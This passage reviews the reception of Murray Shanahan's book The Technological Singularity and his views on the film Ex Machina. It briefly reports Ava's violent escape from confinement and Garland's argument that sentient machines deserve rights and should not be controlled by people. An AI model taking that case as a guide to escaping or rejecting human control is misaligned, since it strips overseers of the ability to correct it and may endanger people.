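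Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes three views of these results. Some people take passing as a sign of intelligence, some think the models passed without being intelligent, and some deny that they passed at all. None of the results answers Nathan's question, because a judge who mistakes a machine for a person hasn't yet considered whether the machine feels anything.

### Shanahan's view of the film

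Shanahan admires the way the film leaves Ava's consciousness uncertain. She might be a machine that has gone horribly wrong, or a person who had to use violence to save herself. The script he read raised a further possibility by showing her conversation with the helicopter pilot at the end from her point of view, with waveforms and facial recognition data. A stage direction called her view of the world "utterly alien". Garland's team tried this in a rough cut but left it out of the finished film, though it is still in the published script.

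Shanahan thinks the cut shot would have made viewers wonder how alien Ava was, even if she could suffer. But he believes Garland leans towards thinking she is conscious much as people are, because she smiles when nobody is watching and has no reason to fake it. At the Cambridge debate, Shanahan used the cut shot to introduce "conscious exotica", which Gayne explains as creatures with a greater capacity for consciousness than people. In his later writing, Shanahan uses the phrase for conscious beings that are extremely different from people, whether or not they are more conscious.

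Garland sympathizes with Ava. He told Popular Science that she is a sentient creature in prison, and that her actions seem much more reasonable from her side of the glass. He also objected to the AI researchers' open letter of January 2015 because it said AI systems should do what people want. He accepted that for machines without self-awareness, but thought that sentient machines would have rights and that people shouldn't try to control them.

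Shanahan's main reservation about films is that they make AI too human. A humanlike robot that turns against people makes a good story, but he told Y Combinator that advanced AI might have no body, or a body nothing like a person's. Speaking to a16z (2015), the podcast of a venture capital firm, he imagined AI as an "ambient presence" on the internet that accompanies people wherever they go. Today's chatbots are much closer to this than to Ava. Ratcliffe's *Artificial Intelligence with a Consciousness* reports that in January 2015 he thought engineers might be able to build Ava's body in 10 or 15 years, but that her consciousness would need "a couple of conceptual breakthroughs".

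The film is more realistic about where Ava's knowledge comes from. Nathan trained her on data that Blue Book had secretly collected from people's phones. This is close to Shanahan's idea of "vicarious embodiment", a phrase he told a16z he also uses in his new book. Garland recalled that one person involved in financing the film doubted that a phone could gather so much data, but had no trouble believing in the robot.

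A listener asked Shanahan why Ava doesn't obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots from harming people. He answered that Asimov had invented the laws to write stories about how hard they are to interpret, and that nobody in 2017 could build an AI that understood them. Even if Nathan had given Ava the laws, she might have reasoned that she was human herself and entitled to protection.

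Shanahan thinks science fiction is "really, really, good at making us think about the issues", as long as people remember that the stories aren't real. *The Technological Singularity* uses its scenarios in a similar way. When Smith asked what kind of AI film he would make, Shanahan suggested one about researchers' struggles, or a hopeful one like Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people and very advanced AIs live together happily. He discussed *Ex Machina* again in April 2025, in Google DeepMind's interview *Consciousness, Reasoning and the Philosophy of AI with Murray Shanahan*, which also covers the Turing test and alternatives to it.

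## How reviewers and teachers received the book as an introduction

Most reviewers liked *The Technological Singularity* as a short, clear introduction by someone who knew the technology. They had more doubts about Shanahan's assumptions, and readers who already knew the subject often found little new in the book.

Ricardo Laskaris, of York University's library in Toronto, reviewed the book on 1 September 2015 for *Library Journal*, an American trade magazine that helps librarians decide what to buy. In the full review, available on OverDrive, he wrote that Shanahan avoided jargon and figures in favour of "thorough and precise argument". He thought Shanahan did a good job of contrasting the two routes to AI with each other, and general AI with superintelligence. He called the book an "evenhanded primer" and recommended it to people with a lay interest in anything from philosophy to science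 fiction.

Imperial College London, Shanahan's university, repeated that verdict in *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book*, and Penguin Random House lists it first among its quotations of praise. It is probably the best-known judgement of the book, but it is only one reviewer's. The publisher's other quotation comes from *Engineering & Technology*, a British magazine for engineers, whose reviewer found the presentation "succinct, comprehensive and commendably accessible for such a complex subject". Publishers choose the most favourable lines, so this quotation can't show whether the reviewer had reservations. Laskaris had no reservations about the book.

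Perkowitz, reviewing the book for a general literary audience in February 2016, thought Shanahan gave enough detail for readers to understand what was feasible, "now and maybe later". He found more science in it than in John Markoff's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*, but less about the people who built the field.

The philosopher Paula Boddington gave the fullest reasons for recommending the book. She picked it as one of five books on the ethics of AI in Nigel Warburton's interview *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence Books* (2017), for the website Five Books. Some people predicted enslavement by robots by 2035 while others said there was nothing to worry about, and it irritated her that ordinary people had no way of knowing who was right. She thought Shanahan helped by explaining "very simply" what somebody would have to do to reproduce intelligence, with the mouse brain as the example.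 A reader who understands the difference between copying a brain and building something that works in another way can see why experts disagree about how humanlike AI would be.

Boddington also liked the book's philosophy. She said that Shanahan ends with Socrates' question of how people should live, and that he shows AI could make the thought experiments of Bernard Williams and Derek Parfit real possibilities. She added three newer books when she updated her choices in 2023. Five Books' *Books by Murray Shanahan* now gives her list as six titles, and Shanahan's is one of three left from the original five.

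John Wyatt reviewed the book in 2020 for tech-human, a Christian study project. He found it "thoughtful and well-informed" and said Shanahan wrote with authority and clarity. He also thought the narrative moved between realistic forecasts and something closer to "science fantasy", and pointed out that Shanahan's presuppositions were entirely naturalistic.

Two years later Lucas Curstädt reviewed the German translation for *MEDIENwissenschaft*, a journal of media studies reviews. The journal's online archive lists the three-page review under AI research, surveillance technologies, technology companies and digitalisation.

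Dubhashi and Lappin complained that Bostrom and the mathematician Olle Häggström ignored AI as it existed. They did not say this of Shanahan, and they used his book as a guide to the main approaches. The lack of criticism isn't praise, but they were arguing against the whole idea of a singularity, so they had good reason to mention it if they thought he had the technology wrong.

### Too simple for some readers, too hard for others

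Readers on Goodreads disagreed about how difficult the book is. One wrote in 2015 that the first third seemed to be for "your average fifth-grader". Another, in 2017, found the book fascinating but said some of the science near the beginning went over her head. A third, in 2021, found it too simple for enthusiasts and too cumbersome for beginners.

All three may be right, because the early chapters combine very basic definitions with a lot of neuroscience. A reader on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing website, found the part on brain simulation slightly technical but the rest well suited to a layman.

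How much people had already read made a bigger difference. One Goodreads reader found the book far more accessible than Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Another, who had read Bostrom and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, learned little from it but enjoyed using it to test their knowledge. In 2023, a much less patient reader called it "a second-hand repetition" of Bostrom and Kurzweil. An introduction is supposed to repeat other people's main arguments, so this criticism is serious only for readers who hoped for new ones.

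Opinions of the second half varied even more. One reader thought the first four chapters had solid references and that the last three relied too much on wishful thinking. Another found the philosophy in the later part thought-provoking. Boddington also valued the later part because it contains most of the ethics.

Readers also disagreed about how cautiously Shanahan extrapolated from existing technology. A science fiction fan complained on Goodreads in 2016 that he stayed as close as possible to what people could already imagine with it, when the whole point of a singularity is that it leaves present-day humans behind. She thought novels did this better. In 2017, a reader who didn't much like science fiction praised him for starting from the current state of the art and keeping his extrapolations realistic.

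### What readers took away from it

One Goodreads reader said in 2018 that she had been unsure what the singularity was until Shanahan explained it very well. Others came away with definitions slightly different from his. Wyatt describes the singularity as a "sudden and disruptive" increase in what AI can do, although Shanahan's definition doesn't require the change to be sudden. Boddington describes it as the point at which development runs away and nobody can predict what comes next, which is close to Vinge's idea. Jeremy Walton, on Goodreads, names nanotechnology as a possible cause alongside AI, whereas the publisher's description lists enhanced biological intelligence.

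These differences are small, and the word had several meanings before Shanahan used it. Still, the differences suggest that the part of his definition about enhanced human brains is the easiest to forget. One LibraryThing reader did remember it. The idea that people might need to enhance themselves to keep up with a hostile superintelligence was new to that reader.

Readers also disagreed about how soon anything might happen. Perkowitz wrote that Shanahan "gives little reason to think this will happen in our lifetime", and concluded that there was no need to panic yet. The first claim is fair, because Shanahan wasn't trying to predict a date. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the book gives no reason to expect a late date either. Shanahan had told Imperial College London that human-level AI might arrive "some time in this century". A child born in 2015 would be 85 in 2100, so many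 people alive when the book came out could live to see it.

Another reader wrote on Goodreads in 2018 that people worried about AI could take heart, because computers would have to become 1,000 times faster to model a mouse brain and then 1,000 times faster again to model a human one. This looks like a mistake, because Perkowitz reports that Shanahan thought existing computers could already simulate a mouse brain, which leaves only the second step. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the extra step would lengthen the wait from about 15 years to 30.

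### Whether "neutral" is the right word

Shanahan is fairly neutral about the future. He gives no date, and according to the publisher's description on OverDrive, some of the superhuman AI in his scenarios benefits people and some goes rogue. No reviewer mentions a law, ban or research programme that he wants readers to support.

Shanahan came closest to campaigning when he told Imperial College London that he wanted to "raise awareness" of what human-level AI could mean. He was assuming that the subject deserves attention, and not everyone agrees. The University of Oxford notes, on a page about one of its research programmes, that some people see superintelligence as a distraction from the ethical and social problems AI already causes. One LibraryThing reader thought Shanahan said far too little about one of these problems, the loss of privacy to smartphones and cloud computing, and asked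 whether an uploaded mind would have any privacy. Boddington dealt with this concern by choosing her five books as a set and pairing Shanahan's with Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which is about harm that algorithms are doing now.

Readers' reactions are some evidence that Shanahan didn't push them in one direction. Wyatt thought his writing reflected optimism about AI. A Goodreads reader who had encountered only hopeful accounts of the singularity recommended the book in 2017 as an introduction to "the darker side of AI". Another finished it in 2019 without believing in the singularity, but felt much better informed. If Shanahan had argued hard for one side, these readers would probably agree more about which side he took. The evidence is modest, though, because people compare a book with whatever they read before it.

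Shanahan is less neutral about his premises. The naturalistic presuppositions Wyatt mentions amount to treating the mind as part of the natural world, which is the premise behind Shanahan's case for whole brain emulation. Wyatt quotes a passage in which Shanahan warns against mocking certain views about the future, because they rest on existing trends, well-founded science and "a small number of fairly conservative philosophical assumptions". Most neuroscientists would probably accept that description, but many religious readers wouldn't, because the assumptions already answer what is for them the most important question.

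Perkowitz had a different, non-religious doubt, that a copy that behaved like the original might still lack a sense of self, but he set this "pesky issue" aside. Shanahan devotes a whole chapter to consciousness, so it would be unfair to accuse him of ignoring the problem. He also states his premise openly, so readers who reject it can see exactly where they disagree with him.

It is harder to tell how many objections Shanahan leaves out. A LibraryThing reader who liked the book wanted more detail and more counter-arguments, "which the author admits to leaving out". No other reviewer mentions this admission. But a Polish reader on Goodreads reports that Shanahan considers how the laws of physics and the limits of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, could slow AI down. Simple extrapolation from past progress ignores such limits. The most useful objection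 for a beginner would be that each improvement in AI might be harder to make than the last.

Shanahan was also close to the people he was writing about. He advised Cambridge's centre on existential risk and had endorsed an earlier collection of academic essays on the singularity. Shanahan (2013), in *Review by Murray Shanahan*, called it timely and praised its contributors as leading researchers who had thought deeply about where AI could lead. Such endorsements are routine favours among academics. His career in AI matters more, because people who build a technology may find it easier than others to believe that it will transform the world. But that career was also why reviewers trusted his account of the technology. He didn't join DeepMind until 2017, so that job can't have influenced the book.

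Laskaris's word "evenhanded" fits how Shanahan treats people who disagree with him, and Laskaris noticed that Shanahan showed "no overt disdain for antiscientists". "Neutral" would be inaccurate, because Shanahan takes positions on whether the mind is physical and whether the singularity is worth worrying about.

### The German translation, the audiobook and the readership

According to the Technical University of Munich's library catalogue, Nadine Miller translated the book into German as *Die technologische Singularität*, and Matthes & Seitz published it in Berlin in 2021. The catalogue also lists a projected publication date of February 2017, so the translation seems to have come out about four years late, when the book's account of AI was six years old.

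Purchase codes in the same record suggest that the university in Munich bought the ebook individually, and that Erlangen's university library bought it in 2023 through patron-driven acquisition, where a library pays for an ebook only after its readers have used or requested it.

Ascent Audio released an audiobook in September 2015, according to the online learning company O'Reilly, which offers it to subscribers. Tim Andres Pabon reads the unabridged text in about six hours. TUM's catalogue also lists the recording, so students there can hear the original as well as read the translation.

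Boddington is the clearest example of a teacher who recommends the book. Her own textbook, *AI Ethics*, grew out of teaching on a Master's course in philosophy and AI. The University of Oxford reported her view that Shanahan's book was a good introduction to the singularity, with insightful discussion of ethics and personhood. Oxford's report isn't an independent second opinion. It also matters somewhat that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of January 2015, sponsored the Oxford programme and funded Boddington's work on codes of ethics. However, she didn't accept the institute's concerns uncritically, and she complained about exaggerated warnings in the interview where she recommended the book.

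*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) also cites the book, in a list of references that includes Vinge's essay and several organisations concerned with the future of AI. The citation shows only that somebody thought the book relevant, not whether they agreed with it.

By February 2026, 590 people had rated the book on Goodreads:

| Stars | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
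| 5 | 140 | 24% |
| 4 | 255 | 43% |
| 3 | 148 | 25% |
| 2 | 42 | 7% |
| 1 | 5 | 1% |

The book's average reader rating is about 3.8 out of 5. Only 71 of the readers who rated it also wrote a review, and another 1,217 people marked it as one they wanted to read. People who rate a book online chose to read it, so their scores can't show what a typical student or library user would think.

### Unanswered questions and a book from 2015

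Several readers complained that Shanahan asks more than he answers. One wrote on Goodreads in 2017 that the questions were important but the last part was "too loose". Another wrote in 2023 that the scenarios would make good plots for novels but that Shanahan didn't examine any of them in depth. Perkowitz made the same observation about both books he reviewed and added that it was to be expected.

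The complaint is fair about topics Shanahan could have covered more fully in a few extra pages, such as Bostrom's methods of control. But nobody knew in 2015 whether a copied brain would be conscious, and nobody knows now. Wyatt quotes a passage in which Shanahan asks how people should live and confront death, and whether humanity has a purpose. Shanahan says that looking at these questions through the singularity is enlightening "whatever the future actually holds", so he seems to have meant them to be useful even to readers who don't expect a singularity.

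The other common complaint is about the book's age. The reader who objected in 2019 to the number of pages on mouse brains suspected that the book was already out of date. He also found it odd that Shanahan never mentions the theory that people may be living in a computer simulation. In June 2025 another reader noted that Shanahan discusses Siri but doesn't anticipate large language models. This reader still thought the book was a solid overview of the philosophical concerns, but wanted more about the singularity itself, which he felt took second place to AI in general.
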